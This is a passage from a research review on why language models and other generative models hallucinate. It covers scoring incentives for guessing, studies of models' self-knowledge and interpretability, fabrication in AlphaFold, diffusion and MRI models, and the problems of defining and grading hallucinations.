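which is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. If a right answer also earns a point, the model's expected total is p². That is still more than zero, so the model would continue to guess birthdays but would attach a probability of 1/365 to each guess. This would make the guess honest without preventing it. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, among proposals for expressing degrees of uncertainty.

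### Whether users matter more than benchmarks

A possible objection is that assistants guess mainly because people like confident answers. Ulmer and colleagues review work on reward models that supports this. If this preference is the main cause, changing leaderboard scoring would achieve little, because developers would still train assistants to please users who dislike "I don't know".

The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that human preferences aren't necessary for refusals to fall, but it doesn't show which cause matters more in commercial assistants. The OLMo 3 results complicate the objection, because most of the increase in refusals came from preference training. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying whether the preference data favour confident wording and whether errors are penalised. It would train copies of one model on all four combinations and compare how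 often they guess and how often they hedge.

### Whether exams make this a human cause

The effect of a scoring rule on a learner doesn't depend on who wrote the rule or whether the learner has seen human text. So the scoring explanation isn't just another way of blaming people, even though people invented exams and choose the scoring rules for language models. A combination lock also uses binary grading, since it opens for the right number and does nothing for a wrong one.

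A program could apply either kind of scoring to a model trained only on the table of serial numbers and random four-digit numbers. For a row the model has never seen, let a be the probability that it prints a number instead of "unknown". A printed number has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, so the expected score is

a × (1/10,000 − L × 9,999/10,000)

If L is zero, the score rises with a, so training for a higher score pushes the model towards always printing a number, even if half the entries in its original data read "unknown". If L is above 1/9,999, the score falls as a rises, so the same training pushes the model towards printing "unknown".

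When errors carry no penalty, unseen rows alone create very little pressure to guess, because a guess scores only 1/10,000 of a point on average. Memorised rows create much stronger pressure to answer, which could carry over to unseen rows if the model can't tell the two apart. Suppose such a model has memorised 60 per cent of the rows in a test. With a penalty of 1 per error, answering every row scores about 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per row, so the model should always answer, and about 40 per cent of its answers will be false. With a penalty of 3, answering every row scores about −0.6 per row, so the model should always print "unknown", even for rows it has memorised. Only a model that can distinguish memorised rows from unseen ones can score the full 0.6 without making false statements.

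## Whether a model can tell that it does not know

Suppose a model invents a birthday for a stranger. If nothing inside the model distinguishes this question from one about Einstein, missing knowledge explains the false answer, because the model has no basis for answering one question and abstaining on the other. If the model has an internal signal that it doesn't know the birthday but answers anyway, a habit learned from people or a scoring rule that rewards guessing must explain why the signal had no effect.

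Evidence that a model can tell when it does not know something doesn't refute the statistical account of pretraining. The calibrated learner in the proof by Kalai and colleagues has a complete record of which questions it has seen answered, and it still invents answers to the others. The evidence matters mainly for assistants, which developers could train to act on this self-knowledge.

### Models that predict their own accuracy

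Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, most of them base models. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. It was better at comparing the options than at judging that all of them were wrong.

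The researchers also had models answer open questions and then judge whether each answer was true or false. They call the probability a model gives to "true" P(True). The largest model's answers were much more likely to be right when P(True) was above 50 per cent than they were in general. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included examples, and models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. One possible reason is that a model usually can't tell whether it or someone else wrote the text it is reading, which also causes the learner's mistake in the two-box game.

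A third method predicts whether the model will be right before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fine-tuned the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Each score in the table is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model could usually answer gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen one it couldn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

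| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model trained only on trivia could partly rank questions of unfamiliar kinds by how likely it was to know the answer, but its probabilities were often badly off. On story completion, for example, it gave almost every item a low probability.

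P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same size with different pretraining data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 46 per cent on the questions only it got right and 41 per cent on those only model B got right. B's average was 48 per cent on the questions only it got right and 41 per cent on A's. These gaps suggest that P(IK) reflects each model's own knowledge, but only slightly. After training on A's results, B could predict A's successes as well as A could, although A was worse than B at predicting B's.

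A measure of general difficulty could still prevent many confabulations, since questions about strangers' birthdays look hard. But a model that relied on it would also refuse to give obscure facts it had memorised. P(IK) does respond to more than the question's wording. It was 18 per cent when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78 per cent when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, although the training had used only questions without articles.

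### Comparing several answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues estimate uncertainty without asking the model about it. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, sampling its answers at random. They used ten samples for most experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model checks whether one answer implies another and vice versa, and puts them in the same group if both are true.
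3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy, −Σ p × ln(p), where p is a group's share of the total.

If the model's probabilities aren't available, p can be the share of sampled answers in each group. The entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings. The following invented samples show why grouping matters:

| Ten sampled answers | Entropy of wordings | Semantic entropy |
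|---|---|---|
| "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" three times, "France's capital is Paris" twice | 1.03 | 0 |
| "KRAS G12C" six times, "KRAS G12D" four times | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Ten different birthdays | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The model seems less certain about the capital of France than about the target of sotorasib if we compare only the wording of its answers. Grouping the answers by meaning corrects this.

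Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 70B about the function of a protein called STARD10. Different samples described it as a regulator of cell adhesion, meiotic recombination or lipid metabolism, so the method correctly flagged a likely confabulation. The method also raised a false alarm about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, because it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups.

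Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy based on wording scored 0.69, P(True) 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity 0.69. The wrong answers included errors that a model repeats consistently, such as popular misconceptions. Semantic entropy isn't designed to catch these, so its AUROC for confabulations alone may be higher than 0.79.

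These results show that a model's probabilities often reflect uncertainty about a fact even when each answer sounds certain. But a model writing one answer doesn't have access to the others it might have written. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models "just don't know they know what they don't know". A developer can still detect the uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question and withholding them if they are inconsistent.

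### What post-training does to calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, suggest how such a signal could arise in pretraining. They also group sampled answers by meaning and treat the largest group's share as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated on four sets of questions, as long as they answered in a word or a sentence.

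An overconfident base model could reduce its training loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. To do this, it needs an internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. It can make this estimate without identifying the correct answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments. The argument doesn't depend on human examples of abstention, such as "I don't know", so a signal of uncertainty could develop without them.

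Post-training often worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint measurements in which GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, which the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes as using human feedback. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions.

Some of the damage is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues tested assistants trained on human feedback, whose probabilities were much too extreme. Raising the temperature setting to 2.5, which evens out the probabilities, largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, it turns 97 and 3 per cent into about 80 and 20 per cent. The options keep the same ranking, so training seems to have made the probabilities more extreme without erasing the model's information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers warn that more intensive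 training might do damage that this adjustment can't repair.

More recent models show a similar pattern. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small pretrained models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. This reduced GPT-4o's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 21.2 to 7.0 percentage points. For a fine-tuned and preference-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the error on medical questions fell from 25.2 to 5.4 points.

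Calibration also varies between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from US medical licensing exams, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time. Similarly confident answers from GPT-3.5 were right only 55 per cent of the time.

Reasoning step by step before answering can also make a model poorly calibrated, even without training on rewards or preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues found this in base models. Their theory predicts it, because a model that hasn't yet worked through a problem can't easily estimate which answer it will reach.

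### Familiar names and refusals

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signal inside the model in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

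For each feature, they took the share of known names that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown names that did. They then picked the features that best separated the two groups across all four subjects. One was active on "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the made-up player "Wilson Brown", on "Turquoise Submarine" and on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

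The researchers tested whether these features affect behaviour by asking the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time, and could also make it refuse to answer a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

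The features also affect recall. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name, and this attention is normally how they retrieve facts about it.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before any fine-tuning to refuse, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to refusals. But when they asked the model whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the known-name feature made only a small difference. A signal that influences refusals therefore doesn't necessarily let the model report accurately what it knows.

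In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote an "I can't answer" response are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. A familiar name activates known-answer features, which suppress the default ones. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model responds that it can't find a record of him. When asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the sport.

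The circuit can also fail without any intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, although the model apparently lacked the fact it needed. Suppressing those features strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. In this case, the model had a signal and acted on it, but the signal reflected familiarity with the person rather than knowledge of the answer.

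The explanation is incomplete. The interventions often had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Signals that a model may not be able to use

Many studies train probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. The researcher supplies the correct labels, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the same information. The probe may also rely on cues other than the model's knowledge. For example, if a question mentions a year later than the model's training data, the probe could predict failure from the date alone.

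Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, controlled for this with 784 questions that included obscure older facts as well as recent ones. The study compared probes with the best of several classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording, subject and expected difficulty. The probes' advantage in predicting whether a model would refuse or answer wrongly was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, the last too small to distinguish from noise. Their advantage in predicting whether Qwen would be right was only 2.4 points, also within the noise.

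Llama had a stronger signal of correctness on other questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the probe's advantage was 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. A larger Qwen model did little better than the small one, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei notes that Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, while the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This training could plausibly explain the difference, but testing that would require comparing versions of one model with and without it.

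Kazei also changed Qwen's internal activity just before it began to answer. When pushed strongly towards refusal, Qwen began 97 per cent of the answers it would have got wrong with a typical refusal opening, such as "As of". Only 30 per cent became actual refusals, because it usually went on to answer. Making it start with the same words, without changing its internal activity, had about the same effect. The strongest push away from refusal turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers, while 93 per cent of correct answers stayed correct. The signal therefore seems to control how the reply begins more than whether the model can retrieve the fact. Pushing along the direction that predicted correctness had no comparable effect.

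The effect on refusals also appeared in Gemma. Moderate pushes turned 30 to 40 per cent of its wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for pushes of the same size in random directions. Unlike Claude, which refuses by default, Qwen normally answered, and all 147 of its refusals concerned events after its training data ended. Whether a model refuses by default may therefore depend on how its developer post-trains it.

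Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features and found none that marked Qwen's wrong answers in general, although the dictionary captured only about half the variation in the model's activity. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features linked to particular errors, such as replacing one number or name with another. These findings are compatible because a feature for swapped numbers needn't be active when a model invents a birthday. Kazei also studied only small models, used Qwen to grade the answers, and had only 30 questions in each of Qwen's intervention groups.

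The objection that a detectable signal may not be usable is therefore strongest for probes of correctness. It is weaker for familiar names, since changing the features that represent them changes whether a model refuses. Ordinary prompts can also change how a model responds to gaps in its knowledge. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions until researchers told it to guess, and missing knowledge can't explain the change because the instruction didn't alter what the model knew. But even without the instruction, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong, so it failed to abstain on many questions it couldn't answer.

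## Fabrication by models that learned no human language

If hallucination comes from fitting a distribution to limited data, it should also appear in models that never trained on human writing. Researchers have found realistic but false output from generative models that predict the shapes of molecules, reconstruct medical scans, and make pictures.

### Protein structures that don't exist

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Most chains fold into a stable shape, but some stretches, called intrinsically disordered regions, move between many shapes. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence. It learned mainly from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024)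 describes the "biggest issue" with the model's new design as hallucination, in which the model "may invent plausible-looking structure even in unstructured regions".

The new design is a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to known atom positions, and the model learns to predict the originals. It learns the overall shape from examples with heavy noise and fine detail, such as the angles between bonds, from examples with light noise. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and removes noise in many small steps. The last steps sharpen the detail whether or not the earlier ones found the right shape. Each output therefore has well-formed local structure even when the model is uncertain where the atoms belong, and the model can predict a neat helix for a region that is actually disordered.

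AlphaFold 2, which was not a generative model, usually showed disordered regions as long ribbons that looked nothing like folded protein. To bring these ribbons back, Abramson and colleagues added predictions from another model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. These predictions usually show unstructured regions as extended loops, and training on them "greatly reduced" the invented structure. They also adjusted how the system chooses among its candidate predictions to favour those with more exposed surface, because disordered regions tend to be exposed.

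The added loops work somewhat like examples of "I don't know" in a text model's training data. They may have helped more than the admissions of ignorance in Classical Chinese did because AlphaFold-Multimer also predicts structures from sequences, so its loops depend on information also available to AlphaFold 3.

A separate part of AlphaFold 3 learns to predict errors in the finished structure and gives each atom a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. Invented regions usually score very low. *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, a guide from the European bioinformatics institute EMBL-EBI, puts their scores well below 50 and calls hallucinations "quite rare". It also warns that shape alone may not reveal an invented region, because some form helices instead of ribbons.

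### Later tests of AlphaFold

The confidence score has remained a fairly good indicator of disorder. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.69 between the score's predictions and known disorder in single protein chains, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. AlphaFold 2 did about equally well, although its design is very different. AlphaFold 3's performance was much less predictable for complexes of several chains.

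Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared predictions for 72 largely disordered proteins with experimental records and classed a more worrying 22 per cent of the amino acids as hallucinated. But they counted any confidence score above 70 as a prediction of order and any score below 70 as a prediction of disorder, without looking at the predicted shape. A false helix with a score of 40 would therefore count as correct, even though it is the kind of error Abramson and colleagues describe. Their figure also includes the opposite mistake, low confidence in a region that is ordered.

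There may also be no single right answer to compare with. Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3*, point out that no ground truth covers all forms of disorder, and that some regions switch between order and disorder depending on conditions.

In *Folding the unfoldable 2*, Orr and Bateman (2026) avoided disordered proteins and tested sequences that aren't real proteins. Most of these sequences come from software that mistakes other stretches of DNA for genes. The table shows the average confidence of three prediction systems, including ESMFold, which uses a language model trained on protein sequences.

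| Sequences | AlphaFold 3 | AlphaFold 2 | ESMFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not real proteins, all lengths | 65.2 | 57.4 | 39.8 |
| Not real proteins, up to 50 amino acids | 80.7 | 71.2 | 56.3 |
| Real proteins | 89.3 | 85.5 | 72.2 |

Scores from 70 to 90 usually count as medium confidence, so AlphaFold 3's scores are a weak warning about the short sequences. For sequences longer than 100 amino acids, the scores separate real proteins from false ones well. A second score, which rates the overall fold, was a better warning. It averaged only 0.35 for AlphaFold 3's short false sequences, and values above 0.5 count as confident. Orr and Bateman assumed that these sequences don't fold but didn't check this by experiment.

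Models that do not use diffusion also produce false structures. In *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) tested both systems on 78 artificial sequences, each a random string of amino acids repeated ten times. AlphaFold 2 folded 32 of them into a coil called a β-solenoid, with an average confidence of 76.7. Twenty of the 32 fell below a plausibility threshold that seven real β-solenoids had passed. AlphaFold 3 predicted 44 of these coils, but with an average confidence of only 60.9.

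When Pratt and colleagues scrambled the repeating part of one human protein, AlphaFold 2's confidence in its predicted coil, a β-solenoid, rose from 77.6 to 90.3. That coil stacked negatively charged amino acids inside the protein, where they would repel one another. *Fold or flop* also found that AlphaFold 2 predicted long helices in regions that experiments had shown to be disordered. Which version of AlphaFold is more overconfident therefore seems to depend on the sequences.

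### Images that fall between the training examples

Protein databases are complicated, so it is hard to tell exactly what went wrong in a given prediction. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues used much simpler data generated by a program.

"Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation" trained a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Each cluster, or mode, followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a number near 1.5 was practically impossible in the training data. Of 100 million numbers drawn from the model, a small share fell between the clusters. This share dropped with more training data, and fewer numbers fell between two clusters when those clusters were further apart.

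The cause lies in how the model removes noise. At each step, it estimates the score function, which is the slope of the logarithm of the probability density and points towards more probable values. Consider only the clusters at 1 and 2. Just left of the midpoint, the score function points strongly towards 1, and just right of it, strongly towards 2. With no noise left, its value is

- about −190 at 1.49;
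- 0 at 1.50;
- about +190 at 1.51.

A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve than the true score function, so the push near the midpoint between clusters is too weak and some samples remain there when the process ends. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the learned score function with the true one, they saw no samples between the clusters.

In two dimensions, they arranged 25 clusters in a square grid and found stray points only between nearest neighbouring clusters. They then made 64-by-64-pixel images with three columns. The first column had a 50 per cent chance of containing a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5 per cent of the model's images did. The model's internal representations of images with two squares lay between those of images with one square near the top and those of images with one near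 the bottom. It wasn't averaging the pixels themselves, which would have produced a blur.

A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with missing or extra fingers. Aithal and colleagues attribute these errors to the same process, although they can't compare the learned score function with a true one for photographs.

They also found a way to detect many of the errors. At each step, the model predicts what the final image will be. For normal samples this prediction settles down, but for many false ones it keeps changing. Discarding samples whose predictions varied too much gave these results:

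| Data | False samples removed | Valid samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For the shapes, this would reduce the share of false images from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent, but would also discard roughly one image in ten. The result for hands is weaker and is based on about 130 images that the researchers labelled themselves.

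When Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on the previous one's output without this filter, errors multiplied. From the second model onwards, some of the false images were copies of errors in the training data, much like the misconceptions that language models learn from people.

### Different patients with the same measurements

A complete MRI scan would take several hours, so hospitals usually take only some of the measurements, in a few minutes, and software reconstructs the image from them. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reprints two examples of errors in reconstructed images. One reconstruction added a groove to the image of a patient's brain, and another removed the evidence of torn cartilage from the image of a knee.

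*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows how missing measurements can cause such errors. The researchers pasted a detail from one brain image into another, choosing a detail that would hardly change the scanner's measurements. They then had a neural network reconstruct the altered image from its measurements. The result generally resembled the image before the detail was added.

If two images give exactly the same measurements, reconstruction software that uses no randomness must produce the same picture for both, so it will be wrong about at least one patient. Better training can help it choose the more common image, but not determine which patient is in the scanner. The study acknowledges that it is unclear whether the experiment's altered images are realistic. Losing a detail that no real brain could have would do no harm. The examples show that these errors are possible, but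 not how often they happen in hospitals.

### How closely these errors resemble false statements

The errors are all plausible in that they resemble the training data. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) notes that doctors can often recognise older kinds of imaging error, but may mistake a false structure added by AI for real anatomy. Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, suggests that generative models often learn local patterns better than long-range ones. For example, a model can produce a six-fingered hand in which each finger looks right, or an incoherent argument in which each sentence does.

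However, not all of these outputs are claims. A predicted structure is a claim about a particular protein, and a scan is one about a particular patient. But an odd picture of a hand isn't false if nobody asked for an accurate one. Aithal and colleagues call such a picture a hallucination because it lies outside the distribution of the training data. Rathkopf objects to this standard for scientific models because an output unlike any training example may be a discovery.

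The comparison is weakest on arbitrariness. A language model that confabulates a birthday often gives a different date each time, and random noise likewise determines whether an image model produces two squares. But *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* found that when AlphaFold 3 failed on a complex, it produced the same structure in independent runs. Gopalan and Narayanan also saw little change in its confidence scores across random seeds. Farquhar and colleagues' method of comparing several answers would miss such errors. A disordered region also has no single correct shape, so it is less like a stranger's birthday than like an abbreviation that doesn't stand for anything.

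The protein results are most useful on the question of confidence. AlphaFold 3 gives precise positions for atoms in a region, while a separate score often shows that those positions are unreliable. This resembles a language model that answers "15 June" while giving the date a low probability. AlphaFold 3 is precise because it samples one specific structure at a time, however many others were possible, not because it imitates human writing. Part of what looks like an assertive tone in text could have the same cause, since "15 June" is also a single sample. But AlphaFold 3 has no equivalent of the words "I think", so its results can't explain why a language model leaves them out.

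### Whether one word covers several mechanisms

A sceptic could object that smooth interpolation has little to do with missing facts. The experiment with the true score function doesn't settle this, because a language model given the true distribution would get every birthday right too. A better test is whether the training data contain the information needed to avoid the error. It is clear from the 50,000 numbers that almost nothing lies near 1.5, so a better learner could avoid the gap using the same data, but no learner could work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, however many it had.

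By this test, the objection is right about the shapes and the clusters. They are cases of what Kalai and colleagues call poor model fit and provide no evidence about the singleton rate. The MRI example is closer to the missing birthday, although the information is missing from one patient's measurements, not from the training data. AlphaFold 3 falls in between. Its confidence scores show that a sequence often contains enough information to recognise disorder, but the part of the system that generates structures doesn't always use it.

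Rathkopf's broader account covers all these cases. There are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, so any realistic training set leaves most of them unconstrained, and a model that generalises will get some wrong. This account gives a reason to expect errors but is too general to predict which ones. Kalai and colleagues' lower bound is more specific and accounts for both poor fit and missing facts.

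The protein results are also not fully independent of people. Experiments often can't resolve disordered regions, so the Protein Data Bank mostly records structures that scientists managed to determine, much as people mostly write about things they know. The cluster and shape data don't have this problem, because a program generated every example.

However, none of these models had a real chance to abstain. AlphaFold 3 has to give a position for every atom, and an image model has to fill every pixel. These examples show that a model can fabricate without learning from human language, but they don't show that it would still do so if its training data had included a way to leave the answer blank.

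## What counts as a hallucination in synthetic and natural data

Language models allow a fairer test than image models of whether fabrication needs human text, because they can answer "I don't know" and image models can't. But a wrong answer from an ordinary assistant is ambiguous, because we rarely know what was in its training data. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues avoid the difficulty of defining hallucination by reasoning about an abstract set of errors, which experimenters can't do because they have to label actual answers.

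### Three readings of a wrong answer

Suppose an assistant gives the wrong birthday for a minor novelist. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, distinguish three possible explanations: the date was not in the training data, it was there but the model did not retain it, or the model memorised a false date.

When a model gives a wrong date, the error fits the statistical account if the true date wasn't in the training data, and suggests poor model fit if the date was there but the model didn't retain it. The error supports the view that models copy falsehoods from people only if the model memorised a false date from the training text. Correcting that text would help. Repeating the true date or training a larger model might help when the model didn't retain it. If the date isn't in the data, the model can only look it up or abstain.

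In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these cases apart by searching large text collections for the facts that models got wrong. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right one was often in the text. When they described meetings between historical figures who could never have met, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so there was probably nothing to copy. In contrast, between 38 and 72 per cent of the software package names that models invented, depending on the model, appeared somewhere in the text, for example as a private module in someone's project.

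Finding a statement in a text collection doesn't prove that a model learned it there. Only OLMo, among the models in the software comparison, had public training data, so for the Llama and GPT models the researchers searched collections that might resemble the training data. A collection can also contain both true and false claims about the same subject, such as accurate reports and conspiracy theories about Barack Obama's birthplace.

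Even a complete record of the training data wouldn't show whether a model still stores a fact that appeared in it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall is the main obstacle to factual accuracy, which would mean that models store many facts they fail to produce. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test for such facts by asking each question again in 30 wordings, with several instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they conclude that the model can access the fact. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation.

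They acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a fact the model never learned from one it can't retrieve. Their hallucination label also covers imitative falsehoods that the model repeats no matter how they word the question.

Asking repeatedly also gives a model more chances to guess. If a question has 20 equally plausible answers, 30 independent guesses have a 79 per cent chance of including the right one. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the typical result, since a Gemma model answered the median recoverable question correctly for about 17 per cent of the wordings, and a Llama model did so for about 13 per cent. But one or two right answers out of 30 are weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

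### The world, the training data or the prompt

Researchers judge answers against the real world, the model's training data or the prompt, and these standards can disagree.

| Statement | World | Training data | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess at a stranger's birthday that happens to be right | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| "People use only a tenth of their brains" | False | Supported by some pages | Unsupported |
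| A summary that repeats an error in a new article | False | Unsupported | Supported |
| "Sherlock Holmes has no real address", in reply to a passage that gives his address | True | Probably supported | Contradicted |

The Holmes example comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* by Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025). They note that a researcher who works on summarization might call the reply a hallucination, while one who works on general factual questions might not.

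The lucky guess matters more for the dispute over causes. The model produced it the same way as a wrong guess, but it isn't an error by the standard of the real world. The claim about brains raises the opposite problem. A study that uses the training data as its standard, as Hron and colleagues do, can't find imitative falsehoods, because everything in the data counts as true. Such a study can show that a model fabricates without copying errors, but not how often ordinary models copy them.

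Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify the world it takes as its reference, the part of that world available to the model, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. They label each claim true, false or unknown, and count an answer as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. In one example, a model receives a document explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model names a capital anyway and gives the country two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false but the population as unknown, because it can't be determined from the document.

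This rule is more lenient than the usual one in summarization, where any addition the source doesn't support is a hallucination, even if it is true. Ravichander and colleagues use the stricter rule, so the two groups could label the same summary differently. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, Kees van Deemter (2024) examined how researchers classify errors in systems that turn data into text. He proposed a logical framework that covers both hallucination and omission, which is leaving out something the data contain.

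Many studies don't settle these questions. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work.

In *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter (2025) objects to any yes-or-no label because errors differ in severity. In a summary of a medical consultation, a false statement that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong care, but the same error about the patient's wife probably wouldn't.

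### Grading answers in ordinary language

To grade replies to short questions, researchers often give a language model the question, a reference answer and the reply, and have it mark the reply as right, wrong or not attempted. These graders can agree closely with people. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people marked 400 short answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each person, and 0.95 between the two people.

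A grader's mistakes distort the hallucination rate most when they mainly go in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a grader's marks on legal questions with human marks, and the two agreed on 88.3 per cent of answers. The grader rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8 per cent of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in only 0.9 per cent. As a result, the grader marked the model wrong 37.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the human marks.

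Abstentions can be even harder to label. The grader for *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test, tended to mark wrong answers as "not attempted", which would make a model seem to abstain more often than it did. On one model's answers, the grader's labels matched experts' labels for this distinction only 75.3 per cent of the time. Adding examples of the mistake to the grader's instructions raised agreement to 97.6 per cent.

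Some errors come from the reference answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000, mostly for reasons such as repetition and topic balance, but two steps that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left at that stage. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) also found ambiguous items and wrong labels in tests of fact-checking systems.

According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), graders that rely only on reference answers reject correct answers that are missing from the references, while graders without references tend to accept wrong ones. Averaging several graders can't remove an error they all share, so agreement between two graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, two model graders agreed on 98.2 per cent of 4,160 responses, but they could have made the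 same mistakes.

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so graders usually split it into separate claims before checking them. Ravichander and colleagues had GPT-3.5 break summaries into separate facts and decide whether the source supported each one. In a manual check of 100 facts, its decisions matched human labels 91 per cent of the time. In *Peerify* (2026), a test of claims made in peer reviews, automatic labels matched the human consensus on 271 of 300 claims.

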